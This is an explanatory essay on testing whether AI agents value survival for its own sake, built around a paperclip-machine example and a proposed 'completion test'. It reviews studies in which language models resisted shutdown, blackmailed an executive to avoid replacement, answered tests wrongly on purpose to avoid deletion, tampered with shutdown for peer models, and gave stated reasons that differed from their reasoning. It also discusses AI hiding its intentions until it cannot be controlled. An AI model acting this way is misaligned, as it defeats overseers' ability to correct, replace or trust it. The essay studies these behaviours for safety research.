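With ten paperclips made, the sum is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Once the machine is certain it has made all 32, the sum is 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Finishing the paperclips removes only the first term.

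The argument from completion applies only to agents that value survival solely as a means, so a machine that values survival for its own sake is not a counterexample. But such a machine would still act to protect itself after completing its goal.

### A drive that other goals outweigh

An agent with a terminal survival drive can still accept shutdown once its task is done. Thorstad's point that some goals count against self-preservation applies to a terminal drive too. Suppose the machine again gives a weight of 0.2 to respecting the worker's decisions. With ten paperclips made, its reason to resist the worker is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Once it has finished, the figure is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The machine therefore resists being switched off while it is working and allows it afterwards, as a machine without a terminal survival drive might.

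Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals. Anyone who argues that a survival drive would lead an agent to cause such a catastrophe would have to assume that the agent doesn't have those goals or that something else outweighs them.

Language models have sometimes put a task ahead of their survival in a simulation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a test in which agents had to cross a lethal poison zone to fetch treasure. Several models complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. The models that held back may have done so only because they predicted that dying would probably keep them from bringing back the treasure.

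### A drive with an end date

An agent can value survival for its own sake without wanting to survive forever. If the machine values running only until 31 December, the drive is worth 0.1 with 100 days left, 0.001 on the last day and nothing after that.

Survival can itself be an achievement goal. A machine whose goal is to have run for 1,000 days will meet it on the thousandth day, and the argument that completion removes the reason to survive then applies. The usual reservations apply too. For example, the machine may keep running for a while in case it has miscounted the days.

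### Survival of what?

The survival agent's drive is to keep its code unchanged. If it followed its definition literally, it would let the worker melt down its arm but refuse a software update that fixed a bug.

A drive could instead concern a body. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) treats survival as the problem of maximising the probability of staying alive through many steps, which is a classical problem for animals and robots. If pₖ is the chance of surviving step k, having survived the steps before it, the quantity to maximise is:

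**p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

An agent with a 0.99 chance of surviving each of 100 steps has about a 0.37 chance of surviving them all. An agent that maximises this overall chance gets no credit for surviving 99 steps and dying at the hundredth, whereas the survival agent would count those 99 steps.

A drive to survive could also extend to an agent's lineage, such as its copies or successors. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a progression in language models from protecting themselves to protecting other models from shutdown, for instance by inflating their scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts protecting another model as self-preservation only when the two agents are connected, for example when one is a subagent of the other or both are instances of the same model. This limit seems sensible, since an agent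 might protect an unrelated model because it cares about that model or its work.

Suppose the worker offers to copy the machine's program to a new machine and scrap the old one. A machine that values its code or its lineage could accept, while one that values its body would resist. Anyone testing for a survival drive therefore has to consider what the agent might be trying to preserve.

### Alike until the work is done

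An agent with a survival drive and an agent without one may be impossible to tell apart while both are working. With ten paperclips made, the original machine's reason to survive is 0.7, and that of the machine with the added drive is 0.8. Both will barricade the door if they have spare material.

A machine that values only survival may still make paperclips in order to survive, for example if the worker scraps idle machines. Someone watching all three machines would see them make paperclips and protect their power supply, and would have little evidence of what each one valued.

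### Agents that set their own reward

An agent may also behave as if it valued survival for its own sake when it values something else. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent that can set its own reward will behave exactly like the survival agent. They give the agent the delusion box, which lets it alter its own reward. They also assume that only two programs can ever control the agent: its original code and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0.

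1. While its original code is intact, the agent can set its reward to 1, the highest value possible. If it accepted less, it would not be maximising reward.
2. While the simpleton is in control, the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly those steps when the original code is intact, which makes it identical to the survival agent's utility.
4. Both agents add up their utility over the same number of future steps, so the same actions are best for both.

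The argument covers an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect that an agent that has to learn this would eventually behave the same way, but they don't prove it. They also assume that the agent can still observe its surroundings while faking its reward. If it couldn't, it would have to choose between faking the reward and watching for threats.

The equivalence also depends on what happens after a replacement. If the new program kept the reward at 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing, but the survival agent would still have a reason to keep its code. The equivalence depends on the range of rewards too, which Ring and Orseau set at 0 to 1. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead, the box could provide at most 0. The model that Martin and colleagues use also gives death a value of 0, so under that model the agent would have no reason to prefer life to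 death.

Ring and Orseau consider it less clear whether their goal-seeking agent can be reduced to a survival agent, because that depends heavily on the goal. They find that an agent seeking knowledge can't be reduced to one. It has to stay intact to learn, but staying intact doesn't guarantee that it will learn, and it can't learn anything new from the delusion box.

This reasoning can affect an agent before it controls its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once the bear is full-grown and realises it can take the fish from its trainer's hands, it has no reason to do the tricks. An AI that foresees a similar opportunity has a strong reason to survive until then. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step for honest work and sees a one in ten chance of later fixing its reward at 1 for a million steps.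 That chance adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1,000,000 = 50,000 to the reward it expects from surviving. The paper's argument concerns agents that aim for reward, so Turner's objection that training need not produce such agents applies here too.

For all these agents, survival is still a means to reward, which they can never finish collecting.

### The completion test

If a goal can be finished, the completion test is a more direct way to look for a terminal drive. Testers let an agent meet its goal, make sure the goal requires nothing more from it, and then see whether it still resists being switched off. In practice, they first have to remove several other reasons for surviving.

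Suppose an instrumental machine has made its 32 paperclips. It still gains 0.009 from checking them, 0.134 from guarding them so that they last ten years, and 0.05 from painting a sign tomorrow. For simplicity, assume these amounts add up. A terminal machine cares about none of these tasks but gains 0.1 from running for another 100 days. A mixed machine has all four reasons. The table gives each machine's reason to survive as the testers proceed.

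| What the testers have done so far | Instrumental | Terminal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the machine meet its goal | 0.193 | 0.1 | 0.293 |
| Also had others verify the result | 0.184 | 0.1 | 0.284 |
| Also provided protection for the result | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Also made sure that no further task is due | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After the first step, all three machines have a reason to resist, so their resistance does little to distinguish them. After the last step, the instrumental machine has none. To tell the terminal machine from the mixed one, testers have to measure how strongly each resists at every stage. They could gradually increase the penalty for resisting and record the level at which each machine gives up. The mixed machine would give up at lower penalties as its other reasons disappeared, while the terminal machine's limit would stay the same.

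With a reason of 0 to survive, the instrumental machine is only indifferent to being shut down, so it might still bar the door by chance. Testers could repeat the test many times, or deduct 0.0005 from each machine's utility for each day's electricity. With the deduction, the instrumental machine would prefer to be off, while the terminal machine would prefer to stay on because it would still gain a net 0.0005 from another day of running.

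### Failing the test without a survival drive

Testers may wrongly think they have removed every other reason for the machine to survive. An inspector's report that the goal is complete removes the machine's doubts only if the machine believes it. The machine may also have a small goal that nobody knows about, such as keeping the floor clean. Testers can check for such a goal if they wrote the machine's utility function, but they have no list of a trained system's goals to check.

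The test scenario itself can also produce resistance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation in language models and concludes that they can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the test scenarios trigger. In one of the studies, harmful action was the only way for models to preserve their goal, so a model might choose it because it looks like the solution to the puzzle. A completion test that gave the agent an obvious way to disable its off switch and nothing else to do would have a similar problem.

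### Passing the test with a survival drive

An agent that values survival may have strategic reasons to let people switch it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that if operators learned that an AI had dangerous goals, they would have a good reason to shut it down. A sufficiently intelligent AI that wanted to survive could therefore hide its intentions until they could no longer control it.

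Suppose the terminal machine thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the shutdown is a test and that the worker will leave it running if it complies. If it resists, it has a 0.2 chance of escaping, and otherwise the worker will scrap it. Survival is worth 0.1 to the machine, so complying is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and resisting is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The machine therefore complies *because* it wants to survive. Its compliance would be better evidence if it were convinced that the shutdown was real and permanent, and that resistance might work. But such a test could be dangerous to run on a capable agent.

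A machine may also underestimate the danger to itself. Martin and colleagues prove that as their learning agent survives risky steps, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, whether or not it is, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose the worker has a 3% chance of scrapping the paperclip machine each day. If the machine lasts 100 days, its survival is 21 times more likely if the worker never scraps machines than if the daily risk is 3%. The machine might then do nothing when the worker approaches, even though it values survival a great deal.

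Testers also have to check what the agent does, because it may agree to a shutdown and then not carry it out. Zhang and colleagues found language-model agents that promised to act against their own interests but never did. Even an agent that does comply may have a survival drive that another goal outweighs, as in the case of the machine that respects the worker's decisions.

### When a means becomes an end

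An agent can also value survival first as a means to its goal and later for its own sake. It might learn to value staying on because, during training, staying on usually went together with success. It could then still value staying on when it had nothing left to achieve.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how training could cause this kind of mistake. In its example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice could mean that she enjoys vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or that she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

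Developers often train AI systems on a reward function learned from such choices. Some of the choices reflect what people enjoy now, and others reflect what they expect to gain later. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale or a constant, it has this form:

**learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value of the state**

Here the value of a state is the future reward it is likely to lead to, and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. The paper proves that a standard learning method can produce complete conflation (β = 1) even with unlimited data. This happens when people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider the future, but the method assumes they ignore it.

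Even slight conflation can do serious damage. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states, which could represent a paperclip machine that fills repeated orders. While the machine waits for wire, its true reward is 0 per step, and it has a 0.01 chance of receiving wire at each step. Having the wire loaded gives a reward of −1. The machine can then keep holding the wire or complete the order, which gives a reward of 20 and sends it back to waiting. Completing every order earns an average of about 0.19 per step.

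Suppose the learned reward for having wire loaded is 1 instead of −1, because loaded wire usually leads to a finished order. Under this learned reward, holding the wire forever earns 1 per step, while completing orders earns only about 0.21, so the machine never uses the wire. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the same thing happens if the final reward is large enough and the wait for another chance is long enough.

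The machine could come to be rewarded for running in the same way as for loaded wire. If people prefer recordings in which the machine is on, because those usually end with more paperclips, the learned reward function may give some reward for being on. After the 32nd paperclip, staying on would no longer help the people who wanted paperclips, but the machine would still be rewarded for it.

Marklund and colleagues give an example in which the person's final goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful for reaching that goal, so a reward function that conflates means with ends gives some reward for taking them. The agent may then never shut down, so that it can keep taking those steps.

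*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a different failure. Like Goldstein and Robinson, Conitzer considers giving an AI the main goal of being shut down, but he adds useful work as a fallback goal. One danger is that the AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure that its shutdown had succeeded. That AI would still want to be off, whereas the agent with the conflated reward would have come to prefer approaching the result to reaching it.

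The shutdown example is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues also doubt that real learned reward functions fit their formula exactly. But they describe a real case from the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to use a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, and the agent could then have earned no more reward.

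Such an agent may have a reason to avoid completing its goal. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient would leave and provide no more reward, so the therapist might keep assigning one-minute exercises and never move on to longer ones. Testers who waited for this agent to finish before running the completion test might wait forever, so they would have to finish the task themselves.

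If the agent then resists shutdown, testers can leave it on and remove the activity it may have come to value. Once the workshop has permanently run out of wire, a machine that wants to hold loaded wire has no reason to stay on, but one that has learned to value running for its own sake still does. That value meets the definition of a terminal survival drive, even though it began as a training error.

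### A statistical test on simulated agents

A protocol proposed in 2026 tests whether an agent values survival for its own sake by analysing patterns in its behaviour over time, rather than its response to a single shutdown attempt. Its first trial used simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid with a goal square and a shutdown trap. One type of agent aimed to survive for as many steps as possible, while the other aimed for a task reward and needed to survive only to get it.

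The protocol records 100 steps of each agent's behaviour, including its position, actions, reward and whether it is still alive. It feeds these records to a quantum Boltzmann machine, a statistical model that uses mathematics from quantum physics but can run on an ordinary computer. It then calculates the entanglement entropy between two halves of the model's hidden units, which measures how closely the halves are linked. The hypothesis was that a terminal drive to survive would link the halves more closely than an instrumental one.

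In the main trial, with 30 records of each type, the average entropy was 0.381 higher for the agents with a terminal drive, and the protocol classified both types correctly. A later run with nominally the same settings gave a gap of 0.577, so its size isn't very reliable. The protocol also wrongly attributed a terminal drive to 40% of the control agents designed to behave unpredictably and 40–75% of those designed to mimic such a drive. In a separate series of runs, the gap fell from 0.863 on the small grid to 0.0025 on a 50 × 50 grid. It was slightly negative when the trained model was applied to agents in a simulated corridor.

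These results are weak evidence that the protocol would work on a system whose goals nobody had programmed. A more basic limitation is that the protocol scores only the record of what an agent did, so a terminal machine and an instrumental machine that produce identical records while making their first 31 paperclips will get identical scores. To tell them apart, testers would still have to let them finish the last paperclip and see what they did next.

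## What tests on language models show

Google DeepMind came close to doing this with language models in 2025, in the study behind the exchange about narrow and general reasons to survive. The experimenters gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of easy maths problems, which it had to request one at a time before submitting all its answers together. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down. To comply, the model had to make that request, which meant it would never submit its answers.

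The experimenters ran 1,000 episodes under each of five conditions:

| Condition | Episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Task unfinished, no advance warning | 7% |
| Task unfinished, advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Task unfinished, instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it and its own files will be wiped | 100% |
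| Instruction to shut down after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last condition is close to a completion test. It used the original instructions, which didn't mention priorities, and the order to shut down came only after the maths was finished. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also each complied in all 500 episodes. If the episodes were independent, 1,000 without a failure make a true failure rate above about 0.3% unlikely, and 500 make a rate above about 0.6% unlikely.

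The experimenters counted a model as compliant only if it made the request immediately, so a model that looked around first and then complied was counted as a failure. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it resisted shutdown in the other 93% of episodes. One common response was to try to hand in its answers early.

A machine that has finished its only goal is indifferent to being switched off, and if it chose at random it wouldn't comply 1,000 times in a row. Something must have made the models favour shutting down, and the obvious candidate is the instruction to do so. The result therefore shows that any remaining reason to survive was weaker than the models' tendency to follow a clear instruction, but not that they had no such reason. The paperclip machine that gained 0.1 from running, but gave a weight of 0.2 to respecting the worker's decisions, would also have passed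 this test.

Google DeepMind's researchers are similarly cautious. They think the results are evidence against a strong survival drive but don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and that the set-up has too many complications to measure one. In a third of the unwarned episodes in which Gemini failed to comply at once, it questioned in its written reasoning whether the notice was part of the real challenge. Among the smaller number of failures after an advance warning, the share was 89%. The instructions also differed between conditions. During the maths, the model had to infer that it should trigger its own shutdown by asking for another problem, while afterwards it received a direct instruction. Some of the rise from 7% to 100% may therefore be due to the clearer instruction rather than to completion.

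The experiment was a response to work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who had tested thirteen models on similar problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task, especially when most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The warning applies equally to the reassuring result from Google DeepMind's completion condition, which covered one task and three models. Grok 4 wasn't among them, so the result doesn't show whether the most resistant model would have stopped resisting once it had submitted its answers.

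All three models are also old. Google and OpenAI have since released the Gemini 4 and GPT-6 families, which they trained on longer tasks than sets of maths problems.

### Stopping newer models in the middle of a task

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Each trial gave a model a truncated record of an agent at work, followed by a request to stop. The model could check whether the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases using records from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test; 3.6% using records from Terminal-Bench 2, a standard test of command-line work; and 1.4% using records from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations with software developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every set.

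One of the six requests was only a notice that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes. It was the only request without an instruction to stop, yet it had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three sets. In the developer conversations the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. This result would be expected if the agents were continuing for the sake of the task. Cancelling the task, like missing a deadline, leaves the agent with nothing to achieve, so it loses its reason to continue even though it hasn't finished anything.

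The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the developer conversations, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer did almost as well, with 0.4% non-compliance. In separate runs where the models couldn't check who had sent the request, that order produced the least non-compliance on both standard tests. The request's wording and apparent authority clearly matter, as well as the state of the task.

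The paperclip machine's reason to survive was strongest just before it finished. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance with shutdown requests also rose towards the end of the recorded work, from 0.3% in the first tenth to 1.2% in the last, and more of the late refusals mentioned being nearly finished. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but still asked to postpone the shutdown, saying it had completed its fix but not submitted it. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9%, and in the developer conversations it hardly changed. Biyani and colleagues also point out that a request's position in the record doesn't measure how much work the agent has done.

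The researchers had another AI model sort the reasons that agents gave for not stopping. In the developer conversations, agents put the task first in 26% of refusals, said it was nearly done in 8%, and found the request suspicious in 21%. On SWE-bench Verified, they gave no reason in about half of refusals. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 always complied when it could check the request, but failed to comply 23% of the time when it couldn't. If an agent ignores an order because it might be forged, its refusal doesn't show a desire to survive.

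Every goal in these trials came from the instructions, so the trials can't show what a model would do for a goal it acquired in training. A drive to survive for its own sake would presumably come from training.

### The agent's fate and the agent's work

If a model is ordered to stop, it may comply out of obedience even if it has a weak survival drive. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving the decision to the agent. In a typical scenario, a simulated person raises a problem, the agent learns from its tools that the best solution would shut it down or restrict it, and the person tells the agent to decide. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks after learning that the report will lead to its shutdown or restriction.

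The experimenters ran 15 models through 142 such scenarios and found self-preservation in 26.4% of the 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include behaviour from hesitating before complying to preventing the outcome. They don't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the experimenters deliberately filled the scenarios with pressures towards self-preservation.

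Tests that removed one pressure at a time gave more useful results. In the twelve scenarios used for these tests, agents cited their own fate as the reason for resisting in 10% of all episodes, and the task in 12%. The experimenters then made two changes that correspond closely to two parts of an agent's reason to survive.

The first change replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's settings and data. Cases in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12%.

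Second, the experimenters changed the fallback for doing the work without the agent. The original fallback had about a 30% chance of covering the work, so an agent certain to do the work itself would have a reason to survive of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With a new fallback that would cover the work, that reason became 1 − 1 = 0. Cases citing the task roughly halved, to about 6% of episodes, while those citing the agent's own fate did not change.

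These results are roughly what we would expect if some agents wanted to get the work done and others wanted to keep existing. The second result is harder to explain by the task alone, because agents that wanted to survive only to do the work should have stopped resisting once someone else would do it. But an agent that cites its own fate may be thinking of later work, or playing the part of a threatened machine. No condition varied whether the work was complete, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of resistance would have continued after the work was done.

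An agent's stated reason may also differ from its actual one. Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning that a few models wrote before replying. In 35 of the 79 episodes in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed self-preservation, it reasoned mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35. The shift in behaviour when the stakes changed is therefore better evidence than the explanations, although it helps that the two agree. The model mentioned its own survival in its reasoning in 4% of episodes under the lower stakes, compared with 45% to 67% in the other conditions.

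Comparing nearly identical scenarios helps show what agents protect. In one pair, someone asks a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes, which left the agent solely responsible for protecting them. The agent could have protected the notes by telling the person about them, which the judges wouldn't have counted as self-preservation. Most of the self-preservation was absent without the notes, so the 54% rate on its own could be mistaken for a strong survival drive.

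The other main comparison used a short knowledge test. Agents deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. This behaviour is hard to explain as a way of completing the test, since the agents did worse on it in order to stay, but it could still serve tasks they expected later. The 19-percentage-point difference is good evidence that the threat of deletion changed what some agents did, but much weaker evidence that they valued survival for its own sake.

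Tests of self-protection also need to check whether agents protect other things as readily. In a scenario about cutting costs, agents improperly protected themselves from removal in 51% of episodes and an ordinary software tool in 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results show that an agent can break a rule to save something without special concern for itself.

### A replacement that would do the work as well

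An agent has no instrumental reason to resist being replaced by a successor that shares its goal and would do the work at least as well. If the agent believes what people tell it about the successor, resistance should therefore be evidence of a motive other than achieving the goal.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, included a test of this kind. Each of 16 models played an AI that managed a fictional company's email and learned that the company would replace it that day. It also learned a secret it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. In one version, the model had an assigned goal that the company was abandoning, and the replacement had the opposite goal. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the replacement had the same priorities and better performance. Each model went through each version 100 times. The table shows how often seven of the models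 resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Replacement with the opposite goal | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |

GPT-4.1 behaved much as an agent with a purely instrumental reason to survive would. It resisted a replacement that threatened its goal and accepted one that didn't. Three other models also had blackmail rates of about zero when the replacement didn't threaten their goals. Claude Opus 4 behaved almost the same in both versions, so the conflict over goals can't explain most of what it did. The threat of replacement still mattered, because none of the models blackmailed anyone in a control version with no threat and no conflict.

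Claude Opus 4 may have reached 86% because it valued survival for its own sake, or because it distrusted what it was told about its replacement. In some runs, the models wrote that nobody could verify the claim about the replacement's priorities. This is Omohundro's point that an agent may be surer of its own commitment to a goal than of its successor's. In other runs, they reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects that a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion of the set-up all contributed, but considers it unclear how much each did.

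The scenario's designers had also closed off the ethical ways of resisting, and had repeatedly revised it to bring out harmful behaviour in Claude Opus 4 and another Claude model. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. The model's job was managing email, which never ends, so it could always expect more work.

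These rates no longer describe Anthropic's models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that the company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That progress doesn't establish what caused the blackmail. To judge why a model acted as it did, Lynch and colleagues look at what it appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and how small changes to the scenario affected its behaviour. They treat its written reasoning with caution.

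Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models without a dramatic scenario. They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and asked whether to switch. The replacement's average score was always higher, by up to five percentage points. Each model answered twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement.

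The experimenters asked each model twice, once as the old system and once as the new one, because a company might sensibly keep its present system if the improvement is too small to justify switching. A model that thinks so should give the same recommendation in both roles. The experimenters therefore counted only the scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system and replacing it when it was the new one. Over 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 the highest, at 77.7%.

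The reversals were most common when the improvement was small. When playing the old system, models raised switching costs and operational risks that nobody had mentioned, then dismissed the same concerns when playing the new one. A larger improvement usually changed their answer. An agent with a weak preference for staying might behave this way, acting on the preference in close cases but giving it up when the evidence was clear.

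A reversal can, however, come from the model's answers as the new system rather than its answers as the system facing replacement. The experimenters also asked models to judge the same scores as outsiders. For small improvements, gpt-oss-20b's answers as an outsider mostly agreed with its answers as the old system, which suggests that a bias toward taking over, when answering as the new system, caused many of the reversals. For larger improvements, its outsider answers agreed with those it gave as the new system. Across the models, the outsider answers were generally closer to the new system's, so bias against being replaced seems to account for more of the effect, but the headline rate includes both biases.

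A low rate can also be misleading. When models answered under their own names and compared real scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse results. A model like this answers consistently but may not be weighing the evidence. It might agree to a replacement that would do the work badly, which is no better for the person who wants the paperclips.

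The rate also depended on how the prompt described the successor. For Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, it fell from 76.6% to 67.9% when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system. For a variant of the model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 33.2% to 16.7%. The description may have made the successor seem like a continuation of the model, which would reassure an agent concerned with its lineage, or more likely to share the model's aims, which would reassure an agent concerned only with its goal.

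Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not motives. The models only gave recommendations, in a role that the prompt had assigned to them, and a model may argue for a system because it is playing that system. The system in use also still had work to do. The results show that being the one up for replacement often changes a model's judgement, even when the successor is better, but they can't show whether the model would mind being switched off if neither system had any work left.

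### After the work is done

Most of these tests interrupt or threaten agents while there is still work to do. Other recent experiments leave agents alone and record whether they stop, keep checking or start doing something else after they succeed. These experiments don't involve a shutdown.

The most detailed measurements come from *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026), which studied coding agents that had to fix faults in real software. The experimenters saved each agent's changes after every step, and later ran each saved version through official tests that the agent had never seen. This let them identify the step at which the agent first solved the problem and count how many more it took before stopping.

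In the main experiments, which tested two open models, at least half of the successful runs continued well after the first correct solution. These runs spent at least 35% to 60% of their steps after that point, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Newer commercial models also kept working after they had a correct solution. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had one by step 9 and continued for another ten steps, while GPT-6 Luna continued for another six.

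Most of the extra work was checking. Running tests, writing new ones and similar verification made up 48% to 63% of the later steps, and looking through files and past changes made up another 15% to 29%. Like Bostrom's machine testing its 32 paperclips, the agent kept checking because it didn't know that it had succeeded. It couldn't see the official tests.

The agent's doubt about whether its first edit had worked was usually well founded. Qwen3-Coder, one of the open models, solved 43.8% of the problems in the main set of Python tasks. Its first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct solution, but in only about 36% of all its runs. An agent that knew this record should have thought, after its first edit, that the problem was probably still there. It would be unfair to call the later steps wasted, because the agent had not seen the official results.

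Unlike Bostrom's machine, the agents stopped. Qwen3-Coder could take up to 100 steps, but half its successful runs ended by step 48. An agent that maximized its certainty, with no penalty for further checking, would have used all 100. Training may have taught the agents a rough standard for when to submit, which would make them more like satisficers. The step counts aren't enough to determine what rule, if any, they followed.

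In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct solution, the agent kept working, broke the solution and submitted something that failed. Cim and colleagues note that stopping at the first correct version would have prevented these failures. A real agent couldn't do this, because it can't recognise that version without seeing the official tests.

How much a model checks its work also depends on its instructions. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which GLM-5.2, prompted for maximum certainty, decided to go through all the requirements again and reread its file, although it had already settled the matter and had no new evidence. An agent asked for certainty may keep checking whether it has reached its goal, even if it would not have done so otherwise.

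Some of the work agents do after succeeding is unrelated to checking their solutions. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), agents could test their own solutions and were told to do so before submitting. Commercial models tended to submit soon after solving the problem, but Google's open model Gemma often kept working. In 43 of 44 runs examined, it never ran the test. It typically had a correct solution after its first turn, then spent a median of 3 to 29 more turns, depending on the programming language, on unrelated work. Doubt is a poor explanation for this, because an agent that doubted its solution would presumably have run the test.

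When coding agents submit their work halfway through their allowance, this is at most weak evidence against a survival drive. Submitting ends the run, so an agent that valued running for its own sake would have a reason to put it off for as long as possible. But submitting is also the last part of the task, training rewards agents for doing it, and nothing suggests that they regard the end of a run as the end of themselves.

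The same caution applies to agents that fail to end a run. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models in simulated homes, where each had to complete tasks such as switching on a lamp and then end the episode by reporting the result. The models saw only the view from the agent's camera, and nothing confirmed that they had succeeded. Models that reported correctly did so, on average, within one or two steps of reaching the goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of its 1,000 episodes but never reported in 201 of those. It mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out.

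That model may have kept going because it didn't recognise that the lamp was lit, or didn't connect this with the need to report. This is a much simpler explanation than a determination to stay on, although the length of the run alone would suggest the latter. Chen and colleagues say that behaviour of this kind doesn't identify an internal cause. Telling the models when something blocked their path or was out of reach made no real difference to how often InternVL3.5-38B failed to report. The researchers didn't tell it when it had reached the goal, which would have been a more revealing experiment. A model that was merely unaware of its success should then report it and stop, while one that had the goal of continuing to run would still have a reason not to report.
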